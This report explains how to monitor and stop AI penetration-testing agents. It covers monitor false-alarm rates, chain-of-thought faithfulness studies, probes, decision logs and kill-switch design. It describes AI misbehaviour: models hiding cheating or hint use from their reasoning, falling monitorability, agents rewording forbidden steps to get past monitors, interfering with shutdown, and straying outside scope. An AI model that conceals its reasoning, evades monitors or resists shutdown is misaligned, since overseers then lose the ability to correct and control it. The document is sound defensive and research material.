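Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alerts when misconduct is rare. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are out of bounds, and a monitor catches 90% of those 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990. It raises 9 true alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 8% of its alerts are correct.

The general formula is:

share of alerts that are right = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

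Here r is the share of bad actions that the monitor catches, f is the share of permitted actions that it flags, and p is the share of all actions that are bad. When p is 0.1%, f affects the share of alerts that are right far more than r does. Catching all 10 bad actions instead of 9 would raise that share only from 8% to 9%. To make half the alerts right while still catching 9, the operator would need to cut the false-alarm rate, f, from 1% to about 0.09%.

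A high overall score can hide a large share of false alerts. One measure in *The First Few Tokens Matter* is the geometric mean of the share of bad cases caught and the share of good cases passed. The monitor in the example would score √(0.90 × 0.99), or about 0.94 out of 1, even though eleven of its twelve alerts would be wrong.

The same monitor would do much better on the agents in *ScopeJudge*, where 7.7% of actions were bad and about 88% of its alerts would be right. The *ScopeJudge* tasks were designed to tempt the agents, so a well-planned test of a web shop should have fewer violations and a lower share of correct alerts. Caldwell and colleagues warn that their own results depend on the rate of bad actions. Given the user's request and earlier calls, GLM-5.2 had a catch rate of 87% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. If it kept those rates in the example with 10 bad actions, it would raise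 about 9 true alerts and 700 false ones, so only about 1% of its alerts would be right.

At five minutes each, checking 109 alerts would take an operator about nine hours, which is longer than the whole web-shop test. A second monitor could screen them first. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first's, it would forward 8 of the 9 true alerts and only 1 of the 100 false ones to the operator. But two language models that read the same alarming sentence are likely to make the same mistake. A firewall log or the shop's order database would be a better second check because it doesn't depend on the agent's wording.

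### Why permitted attacks set off alarms

A reasoning monitor, like a classifier trained on ordinary coding, can mistake permitted attacks for misbehavior, because a security agent writes about passwords, exploits and getting past a login page as part of its job. If the operator sets the monitor's threshold using ordinary office work, the web-shop agent may exceed it in the first ten minutes. The operator should therefore set the threshold using harmless runs of permitted attacks, preferably rehearsals on a copy of the shop.

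*Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that monitors tend to react more to local patterns of wording than to the model's overall conduct. Their verdicts can also vary on the same prompt, and the researchers gathered 7,352 pairs of responses in which a monitor was right once and wrong once. An operator could have the monitor read a doubtful passage several times and count the votes, which should reduce random errors but not a consistent bias against the word "exploit".

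In *ScopeJudge*, however, GLM-5.2 flagged slightly fewer calls when it received the agent's reasoning and the full tool results, so alarming vocabulary doesn't seem to have been the main problem. Its errors probably had more to do with where the boundary lies, which even experts find hard to judge. The five testers disagreed about 12% of the calls, and when Caldwell and colleagues compared each tester with the majority of the others, the average F1 was 0.78. GLM-5.2's best was 0.66. Some of its "false" alerts may well concern calls that one or two of the testers would have stopped, and in a real test such a call is a good reason to phone the client.

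Requiring monitors to cite evidence for their alerts can help. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tested monitors on 100 samples per benchmark, half of which contained a decision worth reporting to the user. Its evidence-grounded method improved detection in all nine combinations of monitor and benchmark and reduced false alarms in eight, though some monitors still raised too many. For the web shop, a monitor could be required to quote the sentence that triggered the alert, name the rule at risk, and identify the call that would break it. An operator can dismiss the alert "the agent mentions credentials" in seconds if the credentials belong to the owner's test account.

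The harness could handle some false alarms without a person by rejecting a doubtful call and letting the agent propose a different one. Korbak and colleagues observe that a monitor with many false alarms can still be useful if it is easy to ask the model for another action. But an agent could keep rewording the same forbidden step until one version got through, particularly if the monitor checks each call without access to the earlier ones. After two or three rejections for the same reason, the harness should pause the test and alert the operator.

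### OpenAI's plan for all tool-connected work

The largest announced use of reasoning monitors followed an accident in July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's internal security evaluations reached systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had long monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents but had focused less on research work. In its August technical report on the incident, it set the goal of monitoring reasoning in all workloads that connect a model to tools.

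The monitors examine whatever reasoning is available, along with tool actions and sequences of activity, for signs of problems such as deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to get round security controls. They are meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

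OpenAI states that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but it comes from the company itself and concerns a case its staff had already studied in detail. The report doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so outsiders can't judge how many other times the monitors would have paged the team that week.

These response times suit a problem that develops over days. If notification and investigation each took the full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for an hour, long enough for the web-shop agent to send the 50,000 searches described earlier. An owner who wants to prevent that needs the automatic limits on request rates, with the reasoning monitor as a supplement. But OpenAI's rule for unresolved alerts would suit a small test as well as a large laboratory, because it makes pausing the default when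 nobody knows what is happening.

### When to pause and when to end the test

A pause can be worthwhile even when the alert is probably wrong. If one alert in twelve is right, pausing makes sense when the harm it would prevent is more than twelve times as bad as the delay. Ten idle minutes at night matter very little compared with a false charge at another company. Ending the test loses the rest of the night's work, and a rule that ended it at every alert would be wrong eleven times out of twelve. At GLM-5.2's false-alarm rate in *ScopeJudge*, an average run of 49 calls would produce about three false alerts, so almost no test would finish under that rule.

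*Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* terminates an agent once its auditor flags it, but assumes that an attacker may be controlling the agent. An operator whose agent has more likely misread a contract can respond less drastically.

The mildest response is to hold one call. If the agent writes that it will try a password from a configuration file, the operator needs to find out whose password it is before allowing the call, but the rest of the test can usually continue. Pausing the test is better when the problem is in the agent's plan or its understanding of what it is permitted to do. For example, the agent may mistakenly write that the payment server belongs to the shop, or that a notice on the checkout page has widened the scope. Refusing one call would leave the mistake in its notes, and the agent would probably act on it again by another route. During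 the pause, the operator can correct the notes and check the logs for earlier calls that relied on the same mistake. A pause is also right when the reasoning shows that the agent intends to avoid a control or conceal a result, even if it has not done so.

Ending the test should normally require evidence from outside the agent's reasoning. Logs of the shop's outgoing connections might show that the agent has caused a charge at the payment partner, or firewall logs might show repeated attempts to reach the partner after the agent wrote that it would look for a way around the block. The reasoning helps to explain such events, but the evidence that they happened comes from the logs. An agent that has deliberately worked against its limits shouldn't resume from saved notes, because those notes contain the plan it was following.

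If the only evidence is a worrying passage in the agent's reasoning, the operator gains little by ending the test at once, because a pause prevents the next action just as well. If nobody can resolve the alert before 04:00, the test ends anyway, because the owner's permission expires then.

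## What the written reasoning leaves out

At 02:15 the web-shop agent writes a short paragraph about the search form and sends the harness a request for another search. The paragraph contains nothing alarming, so the reasoning monitor raises no alert. How much this should reassure the operator depends on how often a model's reasoning omits something that affected its action. Researchers have measured this by deliberately introducing something that influences a model's action, then checking whether its reasoning mentions it.

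### Hints that models used but didn't mention

Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it states what actually determined the model's output. This is hard to check, because nobody can see the real cause by looking at a finished answer. The usual experiment gets round the problem by adding a cause:

1. Researchers give a model a multiple-choice question and note its answer, say C.
2. They ask the same question again with a hint that points to another option, say A.
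3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to A. Apart from a few switches due to chance, the hint must have caused them.
4. They read the reasoning behind the second answer and count how often it mentions the hint.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of whether models' explanations mention what influenced their answers. In one variant, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right option was always A, and the models then chose A more often on a new question. In another, the user suggested an answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36% across 13 kinds of task. The models justified the option the prompt favoured as if the question itself supported it. Of the 426 explanations of biased answers that the researchers reviewed, only one mentioned what had influenced the model.

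Those models had no special training in long reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that had such training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, with six kinds of hint. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. Another told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to a system, then gave it the answer. On average, Claude mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time and R1 did so 39% of the time. For the unauthorised-access hint, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1.

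The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average, so the models didn't omit the hints to save space. They also mentioned the hints less often on harder questions. Claude's rate was 44% lower, in relative terms, on graduate-level science questions than on an easier set, and R1's was 32% lower. Further training that rewarded only correct results raised Claude's rate at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on the easier set and 20% on the harder one.

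These figures don't mean that an operator would miss three-quarters of an agent's forbidden steps. Copying an answer from a hint takes hardly any thought, so the model has little need to write about it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this criticism in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) with hints that the model had to work out before it could use them. The written reasoning nearly always showed that work. Even with easy hints, a reader could usually tell from the text that the model had used them, though the model never acknowledged it.

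Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models asked whether one thing was larger than another, and then asked the reverse, sometimes gave the same answer to both and argued plausibly each time. The arguments therefore can't have determined the answers. GPT-4o-mini did this on 13% of pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning did so on only 0.04%. Claude's rate is far lower than its omission rate in the hint experiment because the two rates cover different sets of cases. Chen and colleagues counted only cases where a hidden influence had already changed the answer, while the 0.04% is a share of all pairs, most of which probably involved no such influence.

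All these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so a testing firm would learn more by running the experiment on its own agent. It could rehearse on a copy of the shop, with a simulated payment partner, and add a sentence to one page claiming that the partner's server is in scope. If the agent contacts the simulated server only when the sentence is there, the sentence caused the contact, and the firm can check whether the reasoning mentions it. A small rehearsal can't prove much, because even if the reasoning mentioned the sentence in all 20 cases, the true omission rate could still be about one in seven.

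### Training that tidies the text

Laboratories train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader also reads the reasoning and deducts points whenever the model writes that it plans to cheat, training favours attempts that don't mention such a plan. The model may stop cheating, or it may cheat without writing about it, and a grader that can't detect the cheating itself will give both the same score.

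In the March 2025 study mentioned earlier, Baker and colleagues penalised a model for openly stating that it intended to cheat. The model continued to cheat at a high rate, but its reasoning no longer showed it.

The usual remedy is to have the grader score only the result, without seeing the reasoning. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it said it could not train the chain of thought to follow policy or please users if it wanted to read the model's unaltered thinking. The Frontier Model Forum is reluctant to recommend publishing raw reasoning for the same reason.

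Hiding the reasoning from the grader only partly removes the pressure to make it look acceptable. Drori and colleagues (*Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, 2025) found that grading only the output can still make the reasoning less informative. The same network writes both, so learning to produce acceptable-looking answers can also lead it to produce acceptable-looking reasoning. Such reasoning also tends to precede answers that score well, and training then reinforces both.

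A testing firm can't undo a laboratory's training, but it can avoid adding similar pressure when it chooses its agent's instructions. If it tries several sets of instructions and keeps the one that produces the fewest reasoning alerts, it may have chosen the set that makes the agent leave misconduct out of its written reasoning, rather than the set that makes it behave better. Counting the calls that the scope check blocks under each set would help the firm tell which it has chosen.

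The firm should also repeat its rehearsals whenever the model changes, because a new model can be better in most respects but have lower monitorability, which is how well a reader can predict a property of the model's behaviour from its reasoning or actions. At Tier 2 of APTS, OWASP requires platforms to track model changes (AR-019), retest safety controls after platform updates (AR-017) and notify customers of updates that affect behaviour (AR-018). The titles of these requirements don't mention monitorability.

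### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, calls the decrease "substantial" and reports significantly lower monitorability at most output lengths, so shorter reasoning probably isn't the whole explanation.

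This weakens one reassurance from the previous section, that nearly all models had failed when researchers asked them to control their reasoning. Forkast, a trade news site, gives controllability scores of 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. It calls the rise an improvement, which may be true for users who want to shape the model's reasoning, but the rise is a problem for anyone who monitors that reasoning.

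The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to work against its monitors, and a testing firm is unlikely to give its agent that instruction. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning concealed within ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring for the web shop, because sending one request to the payment partner needs little reasoning.

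OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct. This could mean that Astra misbehaved less or that its misconduct was harder to notice, and the overview doesn't explain how much the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning. Astra was also better at staying within its authorised scope in OpenAI's other alignment tests, which supports the first explanation.

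An agent that goes out of bounds less often might still commit just as many violations that nobody notices, or more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an older agent goes out of bounds ten times in 1,000 tests and a monitor catches eight. A newer agent does so five times in 1,000 tests, but the monitor catches only two. Total violations fall by half, but unnoticed ones rise from two to three. An operator choosing a model therefore needs to know both how often each agent goes out of bounds and how often the monitor catches it. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment beyond its chain of thought.

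### Summaries instead of reasoning

Most testing firms rent a model from a laboratory, and the laboratory decides how much of the reasoning they receive. In 2025 the three largest providers offered mainly summaries. OpenAI hid its models' raw reasoning and let developers request a summary. Anthropic introduced summaries with its Claude 4 models in May, using a smaller model to condense long passages. It said about 95% of reasoning was short enough to show in full, and customers who needed all of it could ask for special access. Google's Gemini interface returned "thought summaries", which Google described as synthesised versions of the model's raw thoughts. Providers change these terms often, so a firm should get them in writing for the exact model it will use.

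A summary of the agent's reasoning can omit the sentence that matters most. Suppose the agent writes, "The checkout refers to 203.0.113.20, which seems to belong to another company, but I could still see what it returns." A fair summary might be "Looking into how the checkout works." A monitor could flag the original sentence, but nothing in the summary would trigger an alert, and the operator couldn't tell that anything was missing.

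The laboratory can still monitor the full text. OpenAI says it monitors complete records of its internal use of Astra, including chains of thought, and has added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use that involves tools. A testing firm therefore benefits from monitoring that may cover more of the reasoning than the firm can see.

But the provider knows less about the test. Its monitor may be able to read the rules of engagement, because the harness sends them to the model, but it can't check the shop's order database or phone the owner to ask who runs a server. In the *ScopeJudge* experiment, knowing what the user had authorised mattered much more than reading the agent's reasoning, so the firm probably has the more useful information. It would be better still if the provider's alerts reached the operator during the test, but OpenAI's overview doesn't mention such a service.

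A firm that needs the raw text can run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines. DeepSeek R1, for example, shows all its reasoning. Running a model locally also keeps the client's data on site, though the agent may be weaker. Full access doesn't make the text faithful, however. R1's 61% omission rate in the hint experiment was measured on its complete reasoning.

### Honest mistakes about the target

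Faithful, complete reasoning can still be wrong. Suppose the agent finds the payment partner's server and writes, "This is a simulated payment server for the test, so a trial charge will do no harm." That is the agent's actual reason for sending the charge, but the server is real. A monitor looking for bad intentions would miss the error because the agent is trying to be careful.

Buchanan's home experiment involved this kind of mistake, with an agent testing the public copy of Juice Shop instead of his private one. Mistaken beliefs also contributed to some of the 2026 incidents.

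Models can't always tell whether a situation is real. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 records of interactions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that it would rate a random test record as more likely to be a test than a random real one 83% of the time. The human baseline scored 0.92, and guessing would score 0.5. Newer models may be better at this, but an automated security test is particularly confusing. It really is a test, and the shop may contain a test account and a product called "sample socks", but the server and its customers are real.

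The agent states its mistaken belief openly, so anyone who knows the facts can correct it, unlike a hidden influence. A monitor therefore needs the owner's list of machines as well as the rules of engagement. The harness could also require the agent to name each new target's owner and give evidence, then check the answer against that list. "The page has a test logo" is poor evidence of ownership, and a program could at least send such an answer to a person.

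APTS has a Tier 1 requirement, "Confidence-Based Escalation (Scope Uncertainty)" (HO-013), that would help when the agent is unsure whether a target is permitted. It wouldn't help when the agent is confident but wrong, because the agent would have no uncertainty to report. The fixed scope check would still refuse that agent's call to 203.0.113.20.

### Computation that never becomes text

Each layer of a language model turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another, and only the final result becomes a word. Written reasoning may describe some of this computation accurately, but the model doesn't produce it by examining its activations and reporting what they contain.

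Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one, instead of the calculation it had performed.

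The argument from necessity in the previous section implies a limit on how much work a model can do without writing anything down, but a different design could raise that limit. Forkast reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", which generally means passing activations through the same layers several times before producing a word. If so, Astra could take more steps without writing them down. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention the technique, so Forkast's claim needs confirmation. Korbak and colleagues had already warned that designs which let models reason outside text could end the advantage of reading it.

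Researchers can also examine the activations directly. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and estimates whether a property such as deception is present. Researchers build one by collecting activations from honest and deceptive answers and finding the combination of numbers that best separates them. The probe adds little computation because the model has to compute the activations anyway, and it could in principle run before the harness executes a call.

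Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested such probes on Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The probe caught between 95% and 99% of deceptive responses when its threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. The researchers still judged this performance insufficient for a robust defence. Their examples came from a few constructed situations, and a probe can learn an incidental feature of its examples instead of deception. Such a probe would presumably also miss honest mistakes, since the agent believes what it writes.

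Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that it had used probes in the live Gemini system to detect misuse, including requests for help with cyberattacks. But a probe that recognises attacks would flag nearly every step of an authorised test. The operator of the web-shop test would need a probe that recognises attacks that fall outside its contract, and neither the Apollo experiment nor Google's work tested for that.

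For now, a high probe score could on its own justify pausing the agent while a person checks the logs, but not ending the test. A low score shouldn't clear an action. Most testing firms can't use a probe, because a provider that hides the model's raw reasoning is unlikely to share its activations. A firm running an open-weight model could build its own probe, but it would need many labelled examples of permitted and forbidden calls, which it could also use to improve its ordinary scope checks.

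### What a decision log proves

APTS requires every conforming platform, even at the lowest tier, to record the agent's decisions, the reasoning behind them and the alternatives it rejected. The relevant requirements are AR-004 ("Decision Point Logging and Confidence Scoring") and AR-006 ("Decision Chain of Reasoning and Alternative Evaluation").

FINOS, an open-source foundation for the financial industry, puts less weight on reasons in its guidance on auditing agents. The first tier records prompts, data sources, tool calls and outcomes, so that someone can reconstruct what happened without knowing why. The second tier adds explicit reasoning, logged before each tool call. FINOS recommends this tier for systems with a significant effect on a business, for regulated activities and for decisions that affect customers. An authorised attack on a live shop would qualify. Putting the record of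 events first is sensible because an explanation is hard to assess without one.

Suppose the agent has found a link to pay.shop.example and decides to continue with the search form. The table shows what a reader could establish from four entries in its decision log.

| Log entry | What it establishes | What remains unknown | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call: send a search to 203.0.113.10 | The harness recorded this call | What the call caused on other systems | The firewall's and the shop's own logs |
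| Reason: "The payment server is out of scope" | The model wrote this before the call | Whether this reason determined the choice | Rehearse the decision with and without the scope rule |
| Rejected alternative: open pay.shop.example | The model named this option | Whether it seriously considered the option, or left out others | Rehearse it several times and compare the options |
| Confidence: 0.95 | The model gave this number | Whether such decisions are right 95% of the time | Compare earlier scores with outcomes |

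The hash chain described earlier can show that nobody has altered these entries, but it can't show that the reasons recorded in them are accurate.

A rehearsal can provide some evidence of why the agent left the payment server alone. The firm can use the recorded prompts and data to recreate the moment on an isolated copy of the shop, then run the agent with and without the rule that puts the server out of scope. If the agent leaves the server alone in all ten runs with the rule but opens it in eight of ten without it, the rule probably affected the decision. If it leaves the server alone either way, something else was enough to keep it away, and the logged reason may be only a plausible explanation.

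Confidence scores are easy to check if the firm keeps enough of them. Out of 100 decisions with a score of 0.95, about 95 should be right. If only 70 are, the operator should treat a score of 0.95 as a sign of overconfidence. An average can hide the errors that matter most, because an agent may be right about hundreds of routine searches and wrong about the one server that belongs to someone else.

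Buyers should find out what kind of text the log contains. When a provider hides the raw reasoning, the platform can log a summary or ask the model to write an explanation for the record. Such an explanation may be clearer than the raw reasoning, but it is further removed from the process that produced the call. OWASP's evidence checklist advises reviewers to ask whether they can trace a finding to raw evidence and cross-check one item against another. Reviewers can ask the same questions about a decision log, because a reason that matches nothing in the tool output or the server's records is supported only by the model's own account.

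The log is still worth having because it can show an investigator where a misunderstanding began, which a list of commands often can't. It also lets an operator correct an agent's false belief before resuming a paused test. And it can reveal errors in an agent's final report, such as a claim that the agent never noticed the payment server when the log shows it rejecting that server at 02:15.

### Why alarming text counts for more

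An operator learns more from alarming reasoning than from reassuring reasoning. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 calls over many tests, and 100 of them would break the rules. A monitor flags the reasoning behind 80 of those 100 calls and behind 495 (5%) of the 9,900 permitted calls.

| The monitor's verdict | Forbidden calls | Permitted calls | Share that is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 80 | 495 | About 14% |
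| Reassuring | 20 | 9,405 | About 0.2% |

Before anyone reads the reasoning, a call has a 1% chance of being forbidden. An alarming verdict from the monitor raises that chance to 14%, which is enough to justify a ten-minute pause. A reassuring verdict lowers it to 0.2%, but the risk adds up because a test may contain hundreds of calls. In a test of 200 calls, the agent would propose two forbidden calls on average. If a reassuring verdict were enough to continue, the monitor would let through about two forbidden calls in every five tests.

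The result is worse if the reasoning is less informative. If the monitor flagged only 25 of the 100 forbidden calls, matching Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate in the hint experiment, about 0.8% of the unflagged calls would be forbidden. That is close to the original 1%, so the operator would learn almost nothing about those calls from reading the reasoning.

A needless pause also does far less harm than a false charge at another company. Reassuring text doesn't rule out any of the problems described above. The agent may be doing nothing wrong, or it may have left out something that influenced it or believed something false, or the provider's summary may have dropped the sentence that mattered.

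Reassuring reasoning can still help resolve an alert when it points to a fact the operator can check. If a monitor flags the use of a password and the agent has written that the password belongs to the owner's test account, the operator can look up the account. If the record confirms this, the operator can allow the call based on the record rather than the agent's reasoning.

The decision to let a test continue should depend on the scope check, the health of the shop and the logs of its outgoing connections. If those logs stop arriving at 02:30, the operator should pause the test until they return, even if the agent's reasoning looks sensible.

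## How a running test is stopped

An operator who decides at 02:40 that something is wrong with the web-shop test can end it, pause everything, redirect the agent to other work, or withdraw one permission and let the rest of the test continue.

### Four kinds of stop

| Kind of stop | What changes | What carries on | When it suits the web-shop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | The harness runs nothing until someone resumes the test | Nothing, but the agent's notes, task list and logins remain | The logs of the shop's outgoing connections stop arriving |
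| Redirect | The operator gives the agent another task or corrects a mistake | All permitted testing | The agent has spent an hour on the login page without result |
| Revoke one permission | The agent loses one tool, page or account | Everything that doesn't need it | The agent keeps returning to the checkout |
| End | The agent loses all ability to act | Only the clean-up | The agent has caused a charge at the payment partner |

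To pause a test, the harness has to suspend running programs as well as hold new calls. Suppose the agent has started a scan of all 65,535 ports as a separate program. If the harness only stops prompting the model for its next step, the scan keeps running, and the shop still receives its traffic while the operator sees a paused test. OWASP's APTS requires a "Graceful Pause Mechanism with State Preservation" from Tier 1 (HO-006).

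The saved state also goes out of date. During a long pause the agent's login may expire, or the shop's engineers may install a new version of the search form. Before the agent continues, the harness should check the scope again and the operator should reread the current step of the plan.

Redirecting, or steering, wastes the least work and is a Tier 1 requirement (HO-007). But a new instruction works only if the model follows it, so steering suits an agent that is wasting time better than one heading somewhere forbidden. An operator who tells the agent to leave the checkout alone should also add the checkout to the pages that the gate refuses. The gate enforces the limit, while the instruction spares the agent some useless attempts.

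Withdrawing one permission is easy only if the agent has its own permissions. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends giving each agent task-specific permissions and an identity separate from that of the person who launched it. If the web-shop agent used the operator's login, revoking it would lock her out just when she needed to see what was happening.

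NHIMG, an industry group focused on software identities and access, prefers staged containment when other work depends on an agent. The operator narrows the agent's access while the remaining work continues. For the web shop, the operator could withdraw the test account first and still let the agent read public pages.

*Guardrails for AI Pentesting*, documentation from the vendor Escape, describes one control that cancels a single assessment and another that cancels every AI test in the organisation. The wider control also blocks new tests and skips scheduled ones until an administrator turns it off. If a firm cancels only the current run, the same faulty agent might run again at the next scheduled test.

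### Why the stop must sit outside the model

Typing "stop" into the agent's chat window will often work, but the model receives the message only when the harness next sends it the record. If the agent is waiting for a 20-minute scan to finish, the message may not reach the model for 20 minutes. The model may then interpret "stop" as applying only to the current task and start the next one. Other agents in the same test may never receive the message.

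An agent's reply that it has stopped does not prove that it has. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop is of little use if the agent can keep using its tools. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, models have also interfered with shutdown mechanisms in some tests.

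The dependable control is one that works whatever the model answers. If the harness refuses every call and the firewall drops every connection, the shop will receive no more traffic, even if the agent disagrees, misunderstands or fails to notice. An Internet-Draft by Sato, an individual proposal with no standing as an internet standard, has the same aim for human oversight in general. The draft assigns enforcement to a component separate from the agent and the application, so that the agent can't opt out and the application can't suppress it.

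A stop switch outside the model can still be too close to the agent. A stop button inside the testing program fails if that program crashes. A stop setting in a file on the agent's own machine is unreliable if the agent has permission to edit files there. Unleash, which sells feature flags (remote switches for parts of a program), concedes that a simple flag would not have stopped the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, because the failure lay in the underlying infrastructure. This admission is more credible than most vendor statements on the subject because it runs against the company's commercial interest.

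Once the outside controls have taken effect and the agent's tools are disabled, the operator can still ask the agent to write down what it was doing and what it thinks it left on the target. The operator should treat that note as a list of things to check.

### A full stop, step by step

Suppose the operator learns at 02:40 that the agent has uploaded a file to the shop that nobody approved, and decides to end the test. A full stop has seven parts:

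1. Block new tool calls.
2. Let requests already on their way finish, or cut them off.
3. End the programs and other agents that the agent started.
4. Revoke passwords, keys and open logins.
5. Close the agent's network access.
6. Save the state of the test.
7. Find and remove whatever the agent left on the target.

Blocking new calls is quick because the harness already handles all of them. The harness should also cancel calls that are waiting for approval. Otherwise, an operator who clicks "approve" on an old screen could run an action ten minutes after the test ended. The gate should refuse every call if it can't read the stop setting, so that a fault in the switch doesn't let the agent continue.

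If a request has already left the harness, cutting the connection keeps the agent from receiving the answer, but the shop may still carry out the request. This hardly matters for a search, but if the agent has asked to change the test account's password, it is usually better to wait a few seconds for the reply so that the log records whether the password changed. When harm is spreading, the operator should cut every connection and investigate afterwards.

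The programs that the agent started can outlast it. A script launched at 02:30 or a task scheduled for 03:00 can run without the model. The agent may also have passed work to other agents. As Stanford Law School's article puts it, "Killing the parent does not recall the children", and those agents may hold their own keys. The harness should therefore record every program and agent when it starts, and run them all inside one isolated environment that the operator can shut down as a unit. Searching for them one by one during an emergency is slow, and the operator can't be sure of finding them all.

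Revoking credentials matters even after every known program has ended, because a copy may survive somewhere. NHIMG warns that agents may go on using cached tokens after a shutdown. A token is a piece of data that proves a user has already logged in, and on many systems it stays valid when the password changes, so the shop's engineer has to cancel the test account's open sessions as well as its password. If the agent found other passwords, the owner should change those too, since they are now in the agent's record. Sherlock, in IT Brew, recommends credentials that expire by themselves, which limit the damage if the engineer forgets to cancel a session. If the test account stops working at 04:00, a forgotten session can be used for 80 minutes at most.

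To stop a running test, the testing firm can block all traffic from the agent's machine, or the shop can refuse all traffic from the firm's address. The shop's block is especially useful because it does not depend on the firm or its software. However, it protects only the shop, so it does not stop requests that the agent sends directly to the payment partner.

The order of the list therefore isn't fixed. When the agent is already reaching a forbidden system, the operator should close its network access first, though this may leave changes half finished and stop logs from arriving. When the only problem is a doubtful file, the operator can let requests finish.

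Saving the state can't wait until the sixth step either, because ending a program destroys the evidence of what it was doing. A harness can avoid this by freezing the whole environment and copying it before shutting it down. The copy should include the running programs, open connections, and the agent's notes and list of changes. It should be stored somewhere the agent never had write access. Because it contains all the information the agent had, including passwords, it needs the same protection as the test's other confidential records.

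APTS spreads these duties over several requirements, all of them mandatory within their tiers.

| Requirement | Title in the standard | Tier | Use in the web-shop test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC-009 | Kill Switch | 1 | Stops the agent and everything it started |
| HO-008 | Immediate Kill Switch with State Dump | 1 | Saves a record of the test as it stops |
| SC-015 | Post-Test System Integrity Validation | 1 | Checks that the shop is as it should be |
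| HO-009 | Multi-Operator Kill Switch Authority and Handoff | 2 | Lets more than one person stop the test, including after a change of shift |
| SC-012 | Network-Level Circuit Breaker | 2 | Cuts traffic to a struggling server without ending the test |
| SC-014 | Reversible Action Tracking and Rollback | 2 | Lists changes so that someone can undo them |
| SC-016 | Evidence Preservation and Automated Cleanup | 2 | Keeps proof of findings and removes leftovers |

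A Tier 1 platform must therefore be able to stop, but it needn't keep a list of changes to reverse. It must check the shop's condition afterwards. That check could reveal an altered setting without showing how to restore it. An owner who allows any changes should ask for SC-014 in the contract, even when buying a Tier 1 platform.

SC-009 also sets time limits, according to Astra Security, the vendor whose staff led the standard's first version. Secondary accounts give the limits as five seconds for a first phase and 60 seconds for a second. The owner should check the version named in the contract for both figures and for what has to stop within each limit. If a port scan sends 100 requests a second and may run until the end of a 60-second phase, the shop can receive 6,000 more requests after the operator presses the button.

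### How much happens before the stop

The time that the switch takes is only the end of a longer delay. Somebody has to notice the problem and decide what to do about it, and the agents keep working all the while:

actions completed = rate per agent × number of agents × (seconds to notice + seconds to decide + seconds to stop)

An agent that completes one action every two seconds completes 30 a minute, in line with the "dozens of actions per minute" that Astra Security gives for autonomous tools. If the operator needs 60 seconds to notice a problem and 30 to decide, and the switch takes five to work, the agent completes about 48 actions before it stops (0.5 actions per second × 95 seconds = 47.5). Twenty such agents complete 950.

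The formula shows where an improvement is worth paying for.

| Arrangement | Notice + decide + stop | One agent | Twenty agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 60 + 30 + 5 seconds | About 48 | 950 |
| A switch that works twice as fast | 60 + 30 + 2.5 seconds | About 46 | 925 |
| Pause at once, decide afterwards | 60 + 0 + 5 seconds | About 33 | 650 |
| Automatic halt that detects the problem in 10 seconds | 10 + 0 + 5 seconds | About 8 | 150 |

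Doubling the speed of the stop switch saves 25 actions out of 950, while having the operator pause the test before working out what to do saves 300 and costs nothing. A buyer would do better to find out how long the platform takes to show an operator that something is wrong than to focus on the instant stop that vendors like to advertise.

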